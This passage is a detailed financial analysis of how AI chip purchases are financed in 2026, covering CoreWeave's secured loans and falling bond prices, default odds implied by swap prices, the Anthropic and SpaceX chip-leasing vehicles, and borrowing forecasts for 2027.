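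With Meta behind it, CoreWeave could borrow cheaply again. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the December loan, and CoreWeave cut the spread by a quarter of a point. Early talks had pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, compared with 5.85% on Meta's own five-year notes from November. The lenders accepted a rate much closer to Meta's than to the rate on CoreWeave's own debt.

The lenders also have the chips as security and get some of their money back every year. If CoreWeave breaches the customer contract badly enough for the customer to cancel, a clause called a cash trap stops money from leaving the box. The investment-grade rating also attracts life insurers. According to Feeley, American rules require an insurer to hold about $1 of capital for every $100 it lends at a rating of A−, but about $9.50 at a rating of B.

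CoreWeave's bondholders have none of this protection. They lent to the parent company without security and rely on cash that the boxes release. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bonds sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by 16 October. Mark's *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (2026) reports that some traded at yields above 16%, with prices in the mid-70s (cents per dollar of face value). The yield on the 2031 notes reached 17.9% on 25 November. Prices then recovered somewhat, with bonds due in 2032 rising from a low of 71.75 cents to 79.25 cents on 3 December.

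Cape Fear Advisors found that the parent company guarantees every loan of this type except the March one and part of an earlier one, so a shortfall in one box could become a claim on CoreWeave itself. Intrator's claim that trouble in one box couldn't spread to another is therefore too strong. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that lenders could pursue the company for $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion it owed at the end of September. Trouble can also spread from the parent to a box, since a bankruptcy of the parent would set off the cash trap in the March loan. That would cut off CoreWeave's income from that box when its other creditors most needed it.

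### What a higher rate costs

Suppose a box borrows $10 billion and repays it in five equal yearly payments. The yearly payment is the loan multiplied by *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁵), where *r* is the interest rate. At 7% the box pays $2.44 billion a year, and at 15% it pays $2.98 billion. The higher rate costs another $544 million a year, or about $2.7 billion over the five years.

CoreWeave can't pass higher interest costs on to the customer, because the contract price is fixed. It often signs the contract before it has borrowed all the money, so if rates rise in the meantime, its margin shrinks. With a floating-rate loan, rate rises after it has borrowed the money also reduce its margin.

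A fall in the price of bonds CoreWeave has already sold doesn't change the interest it pays on them. Its 2031 notes pay $9.75 a year on every $100 of face value, whether they trade at par or at 74 cents on the dollar. That is why its average borrowing cost was still 7.9% in the third quarter, when its bonds were already falling. Someone who buys the 2031 notes at 74 cents earns 13% a year from the interest alone, and gains the other 26 cents if CoreWeave repays in full.

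CoreWeave can avoid paying 15% or more as long as it doesn't need to sell more bonds of this kind. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November that it didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. He expected the parent company to take on less than $5 billion of new debt in that time. That plan looks workable if the boxes raise 90% of what they need, but if lenders cut that to 75%, customers or shareholders would have to put in several billion dollars more.

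### Palihapitiya's argument in October

Palihapitiya began his account on the 17 October podcast with credit default swaps, because he thought they showed how informed investors priced the risk. The cost of protection against a CoreWeave default had risen to about 953 basis points a year. He thought the market was frightened because CoreWeave had sold its computing at fixed prices and still had to raise another $35 billion to deliver it. By his figures, the company was paying about 8.5% interest on average, and new borrowing might cost much more. Three customers supplied 75% of its revenue.

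His team estimated that CoreWeave was about $5 billion from break-even. He described a loop in which higher borrowing costs would reduce the company's margin, which would make lenders more nervous. But he didn't think CoreWeave was in real danger. He called the situation a "confidence game" and expected it to settle within a month.

Under the terms of the repayment example, CoreWeave would pay roughly $1.9 billion more each year for five years if it borrowed the whole $35 billion at 15% instead of 7%. Palihapitiya didn't say whether the $5 billion was a yearly margin or the total margin on all the contracts. If it was yearly, it would cover the extra payments more than two and a half times. If it was the total, the extra payments would use it up in less than three years, and CoreWeave would then lose money on the contracts.

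Palihapitiya said that CoreWeave could in theory have to pay 15% on all its future financing. So far its loans secured by chips and customer contracts haven't reached that rate, and the December loan cost about half that. But his one-month forecast was too optimistic, because swap prices set a record on 25 November and began to ease noticeably only in the week of the Meta loan.

He also put too much weight on government bond yields. According to Zitron's *Credit Crunch* (2026), the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.33% in early October to 4.93% by the end of November. Over roughly the same period, CoreWeave's bond yields rose from about 15% to almost 18%. Investors were demanding higher yields because of the risk of lending to CoreWeave, or to AI borrowers in general.

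Palihapitiya's strongest point is that CoreWeave depends on three customers. Each loan may be backed by a sound contract, but if Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI decided to rent less, CoreWeave would have trouble filling its data centers when the current contracts end. Its data center leases reportedly run 12 to 15 years, so each building will need two or three successive customer contracts.

### From swap prices to default odds

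Palihapitiya said the swaps implied a default risk of 16% a year and 55% over five years, which he compared to a coin toss. The usual assumption that lenders recover 40% after a default gives a yearly rate of

0.0953 / 0.6 ≈ 0.159, or about 16%.

That rate applies only to a company that has survived so far. With continuous compounding, the chance of surviving five years is *e* raised to the power of −0.159 × 5, or about 45%, so the chance of default is about 55%.

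The same method explains most of the other default odds in the press. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default peaked above 1,140 basis points in mid-October, then fell to about 1,038.

| Date | Swap price, basis points | Five-year odds by this method | Published odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast of 17 October | 953 | 55% | 55% |
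| Mid-October peak | 1,140 | 61% | 63% |
| 25 November | 1,314 | 67% | 68% |

The 63% figure comes from Mark (2026), *AI credit cracks*, dated 15 October, and the 68% figure from Prior (2026), *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*. Palihapitiya's odds were lower than Mark's mainly because he used an earlier price in a week when prices were jumping. By 3 December the price had fallen more than two percentage points from the previous week, but it was still over twice its June level.

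The price includes the seller's compensation for bearing the risk, so none of these figures is a forecast of how often companies like CoreWeave default. That compensation is probably large here, since CoreWeave would most likely fail in a general AI slump, when the seller's other investments would be falling too. Nobody can observe the split directly, but if half of the 953 basis points were compensation for risk, the yearly default rate would be about 8%, and the chance of default within five years would be 33%.

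Demand for insurance can also raise its price. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) describes investors buying swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle for protection. A bank that has lent to CoreWeave may pay more than the insurance seems worth because it needs to reduce its exposure.

The 40% recovery rate could also easily be too high for unsecured creditors, because secured lenders have first claim on the chips and contracts. If unsecured creditors recovered only 20%, a price of 953 basis points would imply a 45% chance of default within five years. That chance is lower than at 40% recovery, but bondholders would lose more in each default.

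During the podcast, the host, Jason Calacanis, read out odds from the prediction market Polymarket, where bettors gave CoreWeave a 15% chance of declaring bankruptcy by the end of 2027 and 23% by the end of 2028. The swap method gives about 17% and 30% for the same dates, so the two markets' estimates were closer than a comparison of 23% with 55% suggests. Part of the gap arises because a missed payment can trigger a swap without a bankruptcy.

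Palihapitiya thought even the Polymarket odds were too high. He argued that CoreWeave couldn't go bankrupt because the operating company is separate from the vehicles that own the assets, and that a failed vehicle would sell its chips. But the parent can default, because it has its own bonds to repay and has guaranteed most of the vehicles' loans. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told CNBC that a price above 1,000 basis points generally indicates credit distress.

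### Do the chips pay for themselves in two and a half years?

David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly the White House's adviser on AI, was less worried. CoreWeave says it recovers its costs in two and a half years, and its typical contract lasts five. Sacks couldn't see how such companies would lose while the payback period stayed that short, but he would become nervous if it lengthened.

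The arithmetic supports him on interest rates. Suppose the $10 billion loan pays for $10 billion of chips, ignoring the part that CoreWeave normally contributes. With a payback period of two and a half years, the chips bring in $4 billion a year after rent and electricity. Annual loan payments are $2.44 billion at 7% interest and $2.98 billion at 15%, which leaves CoreWeave with $1.56 billion or $1.02 billion. The rate would have to reach almost 29% before the payments used up the full $4 billion.

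A longer payback period leaves much less room for high interest rates. The chips can repay the loan only if they earn back their cost within 4.1 years at 7% interest, or within about 3.4 years at 15%. A project with a four-year payback could repay its loan at 7% but not at 15%.

CoreWeave's accounts don't yet show the profits that a payback of two and a half years would suggest. To pay back the $10 billion of chips in that time, the contract would have to bring in $4 billion a year after running costs. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so the chips would add $1.67 billion a year to its expenses and leave $2.33 billion of operating profit. Even if rent, electricity and other running costs used up half of what the customer paid, that profit would be 29% of revenue. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's adjusted operating profit was $379 million, or 10.4% of revenue, and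 its interest bill was $846 million.

Rapid growth explains some of the difference, since CoreWeave has to hire people and prepare sites before customers start paying. In September it had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but only about 1.7 in use. The margin should rise as more sites open. But for the December quarter, CoreWeave forecasts interest of at least $1.05 billion, while its full-year forecast implies adjusted operating profit of no more than $847 million. The payback figure may be accurate for a typical contract and still leave out much of what the company spends to get that contract running.

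The useful life of the chips is also in dispute. CoreWeave's competitor Nebius assumes five years, having raised its estimate from four in January. If CoreWeave used four years, the yearly expense on $10 billion of chips would be $2.5 billion instead of $1.67 billion, and the operating profit in the example would fall by more than a third, though the cash available to repay the loan would be the same. On the podcast, the venture investor Ben Horowitz said that chips once expected to last three to five years were now lasting six to eight. If he is right, CoreWeave's six-year estimate isn't obviously too generous.

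Rental prices provide some evidence for both sides. Feeley cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis that shows the hourly price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip falling by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Prices rose in 2026. Intrator said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity*, 2026). In November CoreWeave's managers said that prices for two older generations, including the H100's, were 30% to 50% higher than in the second quarter. These are the company's own statements, but Oracle has also renewed old chip contracts at higher prices.

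During a fixed-price contract, these swings hardly affect repayment. They matter if the customer leaves, because lenders then depend on what the chips can earn elsewhere. Feeley imagines a $700 million loan secured by $1 billion of chips. If resale values followed the earlier fall in rents, the chips would be worth $430 million after two years.

His comparison leaves out repayments, which make a large difference. If the box repaid the $700 million in five equal yearly payments at 7% interest, it would owe $448 million after two years, only slightly more than the chips were worth. With a $900 million loan on the same terms, it would owe $576 million, and the lenders would be short by almost $150 million if they had to sell the chips, so lenders who advance 90% are relying heavily on the customer staying.

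The August loan carries more of this risk. If its vehicle repays the $2.6 billion in equal sums over five years, it will still owe roughly $1.2 billion when a typical three-year contract ends. CoreWeave will then have to renew the contract or find another customer at 2029 market prices. In return, CoreWeave can charge more for short contracts, which it says bring in over $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $20 million to $25 million for contracts of four or five years. At those prices, a three-year contract would bring in about as much in total as a five-year one.

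Horowitz's company Loudcloud rented out computing during the dot-com boom, when bandwidth was so scarce that buyers had to sign three-year contracts. He recalled that the price of bandwidth fell from $15 a unit in 1999 to 50 cents in 2001, which ruined anyone who had borrowed to buy it. He believes AI is different because demand exceeds supply and chip prices are rising. But he said the neocloud business frightened him, and his firm doesn't invest in it.

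### Idle chips and failing neoclouds

On 25 October, a week after the podcast, Palihapitiya extended his argument from CoreWeave to the whole neocloud business. He quoted an X post by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, saying that a lot of "stranded compute" would end up in partly finished data centers. In the same message, Palihapitiya called neoclouds poorly capitalized and predicted idle computing in 2027. He also complained that hyperscalers took three months to agree on a confidentiality contract, according to 24/7 Wall St.

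Musk was harsher in his reply, saying that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers. He expected "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Musk has an interest in this argument because SpaceX also borrows to buy AI chips and has income from rockets and satellite internet.

The two men were describing a shortage of finished, powered buildings, which can leave chips idle even when customers want them. In the third quarter, CoreWeave brought deliveries forward and spent $14.5 billion, up to $3 billion more than planned, but didn't raise its year-end target for power in use, so some of the equipment may sit idle at first. 24/7 Wall St., citing The Information, reports that tenants now demand penalties of more than $5 million a day from the builders of late data centers, up from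 about $1 million earlier in 2026.

Musk's claim about lending doesn't fit CoreWeave's December loan. The company has almost no income outside AI data centers, yet investors offered its financing vehicle more than twice the amount it sought. A neocloud with a contract from Meta or Microsoft can evidently still borrow, but one that serves startups or buys chips before finding a customer has much less to offer a lender. CoreWeave is also far larger than most of the companies Musk had in mind, so its loan is weak evidence about whether they can borrow.

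If many of the smaller companies fail, their equipment may stay in use while their lenders take the loss. Feeley compares them with Global Crossing, which spent more than $15 billion on a fiber-optic network before going bankrupt. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million in 2003, after a restructuring cut about $11 billion of debt and preferred stock to $200 million. The cables carried traffic for years afterwards. AI chips will age faster than cables, so Feeley expects buyers to pay mainly for the sites and their power connections, the kind of assets Palihapitiya owns.

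## Anthropic and SpaceX: chips financed by private lenders

CoreWeave borrows to buy chips and rents them to AI companies. Anthropic and SpaceX, which use such chips, have arranged for investment funds to set up vehicles that borrow money and buy the chips for them. Anthropic's vehicle raised about $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly at 5.75%, because the chip company Broadcom promised to cover the main lenders' losses. SpaceX's vehicle raised about $44 billion in November, and SpaceX will pay about 8.28%. No such promise was announced for that deal. In both deals, the vehicle owes the debt and repays it with the rent the AI company owes.

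### Anthropic's vehicle and Broadcom's guarantee

Apollo and Blackstone, two of the largest investors in private credit, led the Anthropic financing. According to webindia123, Palihapitiya said in his October post on private credit that the bank UBS had called it the largest private credit deal on record. In the same quarter, direct lenders made only about $23 billion of loans to US companies owned by private equity firms.

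The vehicle buys TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps develop, and leases them to Anthropic. According to 华尔街见闻, banks bought $6 billion of the vehicle's senior notes at one percentage point above Treasury yields, and insurers and other institutions bought another $24 billion at 5.75%. Junior notes, whose holders are repaid only after the senior lenders, raised $4.5 billion at 8.5%. Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo, put in $800 million of equity, so it owns the vehicle and its chips.

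If Anthropic misses rent payments for long enough, the vehicle will sell the chips. If the sale doesn't repay the senior lenders in full, Broadcom must pay them the difference. If Anthropic stopped paying before the vehicle had repaid any debt, and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders $10 billion, and the junior lenders and Atlas would lose everything. If the chips sold for $32 billion in the same situation, Broadcom would owe nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion.

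The senior lenders therefore depend on Broadcom more than on Anthropic. The junior rate is 2.75 percentage points higher, which would add $660 million a year in interest on the $24 billion of senior notes. Broadcom's promise saves less than that, because part of the higher rate pays the junior lenders for being repaid last. 李 reports in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台* ("Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone build a $35 billion AI financing platform") that the junior notes sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which would make their true cost slightly higher than 8.5%.

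If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would have to compensate the lenders while losing Anthropic's orders, which weakens the guarantee. Anthropic is likely to become Broadcom's largest customer for computing chips in 2027, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. Used TPUs would probably also sell badly, since fewer companies are set up to run them than Nvidia's chips. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2027, so it could probably afford a $10 billion payment, but that forecast presumably relies on Anthropic's orders.

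The June financing was the first under a Broadcom program that, according to Law360's *5 Firms Advise On Apollo-Led $35B Broadcom AI Financing*, is also meant to serve OpenAI. On 26 October, banks announced a $63 billion arrangement in which another new vehicle will lease Broadcom equipment to Anthropic. The first deliveries are due in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic*, 2026).

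### Paying the rent with IOUs

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Under a contract from March 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary that owes Broadcom rent for chips can hand over notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes normally carry 9% interest. Each quarter, Anthropic adds this interest to the amount owed instead of paying it in cash, so a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

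The $42 billion would cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year TPU lease. Broadcom could convert the notes into Anthropic shares, in which case Anthropic would never repay them in cash. Anthropic said it didn't expect to issue any notes before its initial public offering (IPO), which took place in November, so the facility was not yet part of its debt then. Each note Anthropic issues will turn some of its rent into debt.

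Anthropic may find the facility least useful when it is short of cash. KSL reports that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and restrict its use of the notes to pay them. The interest rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". At that rate, a $1 billion note would grow to $1.9 billion in five years. Anthropic has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

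### How SpaceX's $40 billion became $51 billion

SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI business, has published several figures for what is essentially one deal.

| Date in 2026 | Billions of dollars | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | about 40 | principal that SpaceX expected to pay through its rent |
| 18 November | 40.2 | notes that Apollo and Goldman Sachs proposed to sell |
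| 20 November | about 44 | notes they sold |
| 4 December | up to 51.3 | full cost of the equipment |

secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026) summarizes the filing that gives the October figure. EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026) reports a similar amount for the proposed sale. Investors then asked for more notes than were on offer, and the banks enlarged the sale, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). The extra $4 billion is therefore a real increase in borrowing. The anchor investors were BlackRock, Goldman's asset management arm and clients of the investment firm KKR.

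Most of the jump to $51.3 billion comes from SpaceX's upfront payments, not new borrowing. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) explains that SpaceX will pay 15% of the cost of each batch of chips before the vehicle buys it, or about $7.7 billion in all. The vehicle will finance the remaining $43.6 billion, which fits the $44 billion of notes after allowing for rounding and the costs of the sale.

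SpaceX will lease Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips from an entity managed by an Apollo affiliate. Deliveries should begin in the first half of 2027, and each batch has its own lease of a little over five years. SpaceX will pay one-nineteenth of each batch's financed cost every quarter, plus interest. If all the chips arrived together, the rent would start at about $3.2 billion a quarter and fall as SpaceX paid down the principal. SpaceX would pay about $52 billion over the whole lease, on top of the $7.7 billion up front.

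The table compares the two deals. The usual length of Anthropic's chip leases comes from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

| | Anthropic, June | SpaceX, November |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | vehicle owned by Apollo's Atlas SP Partners | vehicle managed by an Apollo affiliate |
| Who owes the lenders | the vehicle | the vehicle |
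| Who pays the rent | Anthropic | SpaceX |
| Security for the debt | TPUs and the rent | Nvidia chips and the rent |
| Supplier's guarantee | Broadcom, for $30 billion of senior notes | none announced |
| Length of lease | usually about five years | five to 5.25 years |
| Interest | 5.75% on most of the debt, 8.5% on junior notes | about 8.28% on average |
| What lenders can take after a default | the chips, plus Broadcom's payment for senior lenders | the chips |

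### Why SpaceX pays more

Five months earlier, in June, SpaceX borrowed more cheaply in its own name. *SpaceX Announces $25B Inaugural Notes Issue* (Pusey, 2026) reports that the company sold its first public bonds, worth $25 billion, including $7 billion due in 2031 at 5.35%. The lease costs almost three percentage points more for a similar term, or nearly $1.3 billion more a year at the start on $43.6 billion.

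The market had changed in between. On 22 October, while CoreWeave's bonds were falling, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* that the financing had become more expensive. The structure probably matters as well. Some of the notes are subordinated, so their holders are paid after the others and demand more interest. A bankrupt tenant can also usually give up a lease, leaving the owner with used chips and a claim for damages. SpaceX's 8.28% is closer to the 8.5% on Anthropic's junior notes, which have no guarantee, than to the 5.75% on the notes that Broadcom supports. It is also higher than the roughly 7% that CoreWeave's vehicle paid in December on debt backed by Meta's contract.

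SpaceX's lenders also have less protection against a fall in the chips' value than lenders in an earlier deal. In January, Apollo (2026) announced a $3.5 billion financing for a fund that was buying $5.4 billion of Nvidia chips to lease to Musk's company xAI. State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* describes the $3.5 billion as first-lien debt, meaning it had first claim on the assets. It covered 65% of the cost, so the chips could lose about a third of their value before they were worth less than the debt. The notes sold in November cover about 85% of the cost.

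The cushion grows as SpaceX pays rent. After eight quarterly payments, the vehicle would still owe about $25 billion, or 49% of what the equipment cost. If chip values fell by 57% in that time, as the rental price of Nvidia's H100 once did, the equipment would be worth about $22 billion. A default then would leave the lenders roughly $3 billion short, and holders of the subordinated notes would take that loss before senior noteholders. A default soon after delivery could be worse because SpaceX would have paid little rent.

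Lenders who took back the chips wouldn't get the data centers that house them. A new user would have to move the equipment or make a deal with whoever controls the buildings and the power. SpaceX didn't name the sites in its December filing, according to Second Order by TKN, so investors don't know whether another company would want to run the chips there. SpaceX could therefore bargain with its lenders even after it stopped paying.

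### Anthropic's losses and the money it has promised

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November, citing the company's filing. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

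When a company's shares become more valuable, so does the right to receive them. Suppose Anthropic had borrowed $1 billion by selling notes that convert into 50 million shares. At $20 a share, those shares are worth the $1 billion that investors lent. At $60 they are worth $3 billion, and Anthropic may have to record a $2 billion loss, but that loss doesn't reduce the cash it has for rent. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they will own less of a more valuable company.

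The effect was even larger in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes a loss of about $80 billion to the notes in that period, when Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. The size of the charge also depends on judgment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's valuation of the notes it holds differed from Anthropic's by $15.7 billion.

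The operating loss is a better guide, although earlier leaked figures suggested a profit. According to 鲍, the speakers on the October podcast discussed those figures, which put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and the "adjusted" operating margin at 11%, implying a profit of more than $1.8 billion. The filing showed nearly the same revenue but a loss, so the adjustments must have left out roughly $2.4 billion of costs.

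The largest number in the filing, about $895 billion, is what Anthropic has promised to spend in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It is not a loss or a debt. Contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone total $269 billion, according to an article Rijo links to. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, Global Data Center Hub reports, so other companies own nearly all the hardware it uses.

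Adding these commitments to the industry's debt would count many of the same chips twice, once in Anthropic's rent and again in the vehicles' notes. Anthropic also usually owes rent only once the supplier has the chips ready, whereas bondholders have already lent their money and are owed it back whatever happens. The $895 billion is spread over many years, with some power contracts lasting 20.

Leaving the commitments out would be at least as misleading. Anthropic would look extremely safe on a list of borrowers, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in October. But its $895 billion of commitments equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, compared with about two years for Alphabet's $1.08 trillion. Unlike Alphabet, Anthropic would almost certainly need to grow to meet its commitments. A default could also make years of future rent due immediately, which makes a lease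 look much more like a loan.

The total should include the vehicles' notes when estimating how much lenders could lose, and the rent when judging whether Anthropic can pay, but never both. Palihapitiya's figure of $340 billion to $400 billion for the whole "AI complex" can't include Anthropic's commitments, because those commitments are more than twice that amount.

### What repayment depends on

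Anthropic could easily afford the June vehicle if it had no other contracts. Repaying the $34.5 billion through rent over five years at about 6% interest would take roughly $8 billion a year, or 12% of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Adding the $63 billion vehicle on the same terms would raise the share to about a third. Paying for all its other contracts too would be harder.

Suppose the $895 billion fell due evenly over seven years, or $128 billion a year. The real payments will follow a different schedule, and probably start lower, but the example shows how much growth Anthropic needs. Its annualized revenue is $68 billion. If that grew by 15% a quarter, it would pass $128 billion in a little over a year. If it stopped growing, it would fall $60 billion a year short of the payments, even before salaries.

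Recent growth has been much faster than 15%, with revenue rising 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Four more quarters at 47% would take annual revenue above $300 billion, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. No company can keep growing at these rates for long, though, and Anthropic signed multi-year contracts after only a few quarters of sales on this scale. It could reduce the bill by reselling capacity or renegotiating, but its suppliers would have little reason to agree unless other customers wanted the chips.

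Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co, an investment bank, told Reuters that the industry's financing amounted to a "concentrated bet" on two companies, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI. The lenders who bought senior notes have Broadcom's backing if that bet fails, but the junior lenders can rely only on the chips, the rent and Atlas's $800 million.

SpaceX is different because it has income that doesn't depend on AI or chip prices. It launches satellites for customers and collects monthly fees from subscribers to Starlink, its satellite internet service. This income can give lenders some reassurance, as Search does for Alphabet's lenders. But SpaceX also has to pay for rockets and satellites, and only what remains can support the lease.

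SpaceX's AI business will probably have to pay much of the rent itself. This segment, called "Super Intelligence", sells computing, the Grok chatbot and the programming tool Cursor, and had $7.56 billion of revenue in the September quarter. The initial rent of $3.2 billion a quarter would take 42% of that, and the rest would have to cover electricity, staff and the chips it already has. The new chips should bring in more revenue, but only after SpaceX has installed and powered them. SpaceX will have paid 15% of their cost before they arrive. If the segment can't cover the rent, SpaceX will have to use money from its launches and Starlink.

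SpaceX has plenty of time to fix a temporary shortfall. It raised $75 billion when it went public in June, in addition to the $25 billion from bonds. The total is more than one and a half times everything it would pay under the lease, although SpaceX raised the money for many purposes and has presumably spent some of it. A missed payment in 2027 therefore seems unlikely. The risk is greater later in the lease, if SpaceX has used up that cash and rental prices have fallen.

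The two deals may not be fully independent. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's prospectus and SpaceX's filings both disclose a business relationship between the companies. SpaceX sells computing, so if Anthropic is an important customer, a slowdown at Anthropic would reduce the revenue SpaceX needs for its own lease. Apollo leads both financings, so some of the same investors could lose money on both.

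### Raising shares instead

On the October podcast, Palihapitiya advised Anthropic to raise at least $250 billion in its IPO at a valuation of $1 trillion, half the reported target, so that it could secure computing for the next three to five years.

The proposed price also reflected a market prediction. In a September post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says Anthropic's IPO will clear below expectations* (2026), Palihapitiya expected a "blockbuster" IPO but thought buyers would have a margin of safety only near $1 trillion. He said recent events would push the price down, and he discussed the risk from regulation in a clip quoted in the post.

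On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The next day, the company set the price at $83, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares rose on their first day of trading. Palihapitiya correctly predicted that the IPO would value Anthropic at less than $2 trillion, but his estimate was half a trillion dollars too low.

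According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale brought in a record $81.3 billion. That is about a third of the $250 billion Palihapitiya had recommended. Existing shareholders sold some of the shares, so Anthropic probably received about $79 billion before fees. The new investors got a little over 5% of the company, rather than the roughly 20% they would have got under his plan.

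If Anthropic still had the $131 billion it held in October, the $79 billion would bring its cash to about $210 billion, enough to cover 23% of its commitments without counting money from customers. With $250 billion from the IPO instead, it would have had $381 billion, enough to cover 43%. In the flat-revenue example above, with a gap of $60 billion a year, $210 billion would last three and a half years and $381 billion would last more than six.

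Anthropic can still sell more shares later, possibly at a higher price, and if revenue keeps growing quickly it won't need Palihapitiya's larger reserve. But it is most likely to need the money if growth disappoints, when its shares would be worth less. It has also kept using lenders. The $63 billion chip arrangement came nine days after the podcast and added nearly four-fifths as much outside money as the IPO.

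## Borrowing through 2027 and the risk to lenders

Palihapitiya is probably right that AI debt will rise significantly through 2027. Papai, the Goldman Sachs credit trader, estimated in September that hyperscalers and chipmakers would sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027, as 卜 reports. Only about $45 billion of their existing bonds mature in 2027 and 2028 combined, so their debt would grow by roughly $300 billion in a year. The Fed expects seven of these companies to owe $800 billion at the end of 2026, and adding the $300 billion would bring the total to about $1.1 trillion. It is less certain that lenders will supply the money at rates the weaker borrowers can afford.

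### Forecasts for spending and borrowing

S&P Global Ratings has the highest of the main spending forecasts. Its August report, *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. S&P forecast about $870 billion for the same six companies in 2026, according to webindia123, so it expects their spending to grow by about half in 2027.

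Moody's expects the same group, with CoreWeave in place of SpaceX, to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元* (2026) ("Moody's: six US cloud companies may spend over $1 trillion on AI next year"). Papai used $930 billion for the hyperscalers, the midpoint between forecasts from Goldman's research department and Bloomberg.

| Forecast for 2027 | Companies | Billions of dollars |
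|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, S&P | five hyperscalers and SpaceX | over 1,300 |
| Capital expenditure, Moody's | five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over 1,000 |
| Capital expenditure, Papai | hyperscalers | about 930 |
| New debt, attributed to Goldman Sachs | hyperscalers | about 400 |
| New bonds, Papai | hyperscalers and chipmakers | about 340 |

Spending forecasts have risen quickly. Earlier in 2026, S&P expected the five hyperscalers' spending to reach $1 trillion only by 2029 and their cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026). By August it expected no recovery until 2029. Even that date depends on S&P's assumption that revenue will accelerate in 2028 while spending growth slows. If S&P is right, the companies will still need outside money after 2027, the last year in Palihapitiya's forecast.

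The $400 billion debt forecast has a weak source. IEEE ComSoc attributes it to Goldman, but does so in a table credited to Gemini, Google's AI. Goldman forecast roughly $600 billion for all AI-related debt in 2026, according to *Elon Musk warns AI industry's cash shortage is "going to be nuts next year"* (Mark, 2026). By the Fed's count, borrowers had already passed that amount in October.

Papai called his $340 billion figure a rough extrapolation, not Goldman's official forecast. He assumed that hyperscalers would borrow 37.5% of their capital expenditure, up from about 30% in 2026, because he expected them to sell fewer new shares. That comes to $349 billion. Chipmakers would add $50–75 billion, for a total of about $400–425 billion. He also assumed that 70% of the hyperscalers' borrowing would be in dollars, which would put dollar bonds at about $295–320 billion. His $340 billion falls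 between the two totals, so it is approximate. It also leaves out data center developers and loans secured by chips, and he thought the chip loans alone could exceed $100 billion.

### The gap between spending and cash

The companies' need for outside money depends on how fast their operating cash flow grows. IEEE ComSoc puts the five hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure at $800.5 billion and their operating cash flow at $707.1 billion, leaving a gap of $93 billion. The table below applies several growth rates to that cash flow and subtracts each result from S&P's spending forecast for 2027. The last column assumes the companies spend 20% less than S&P expects.

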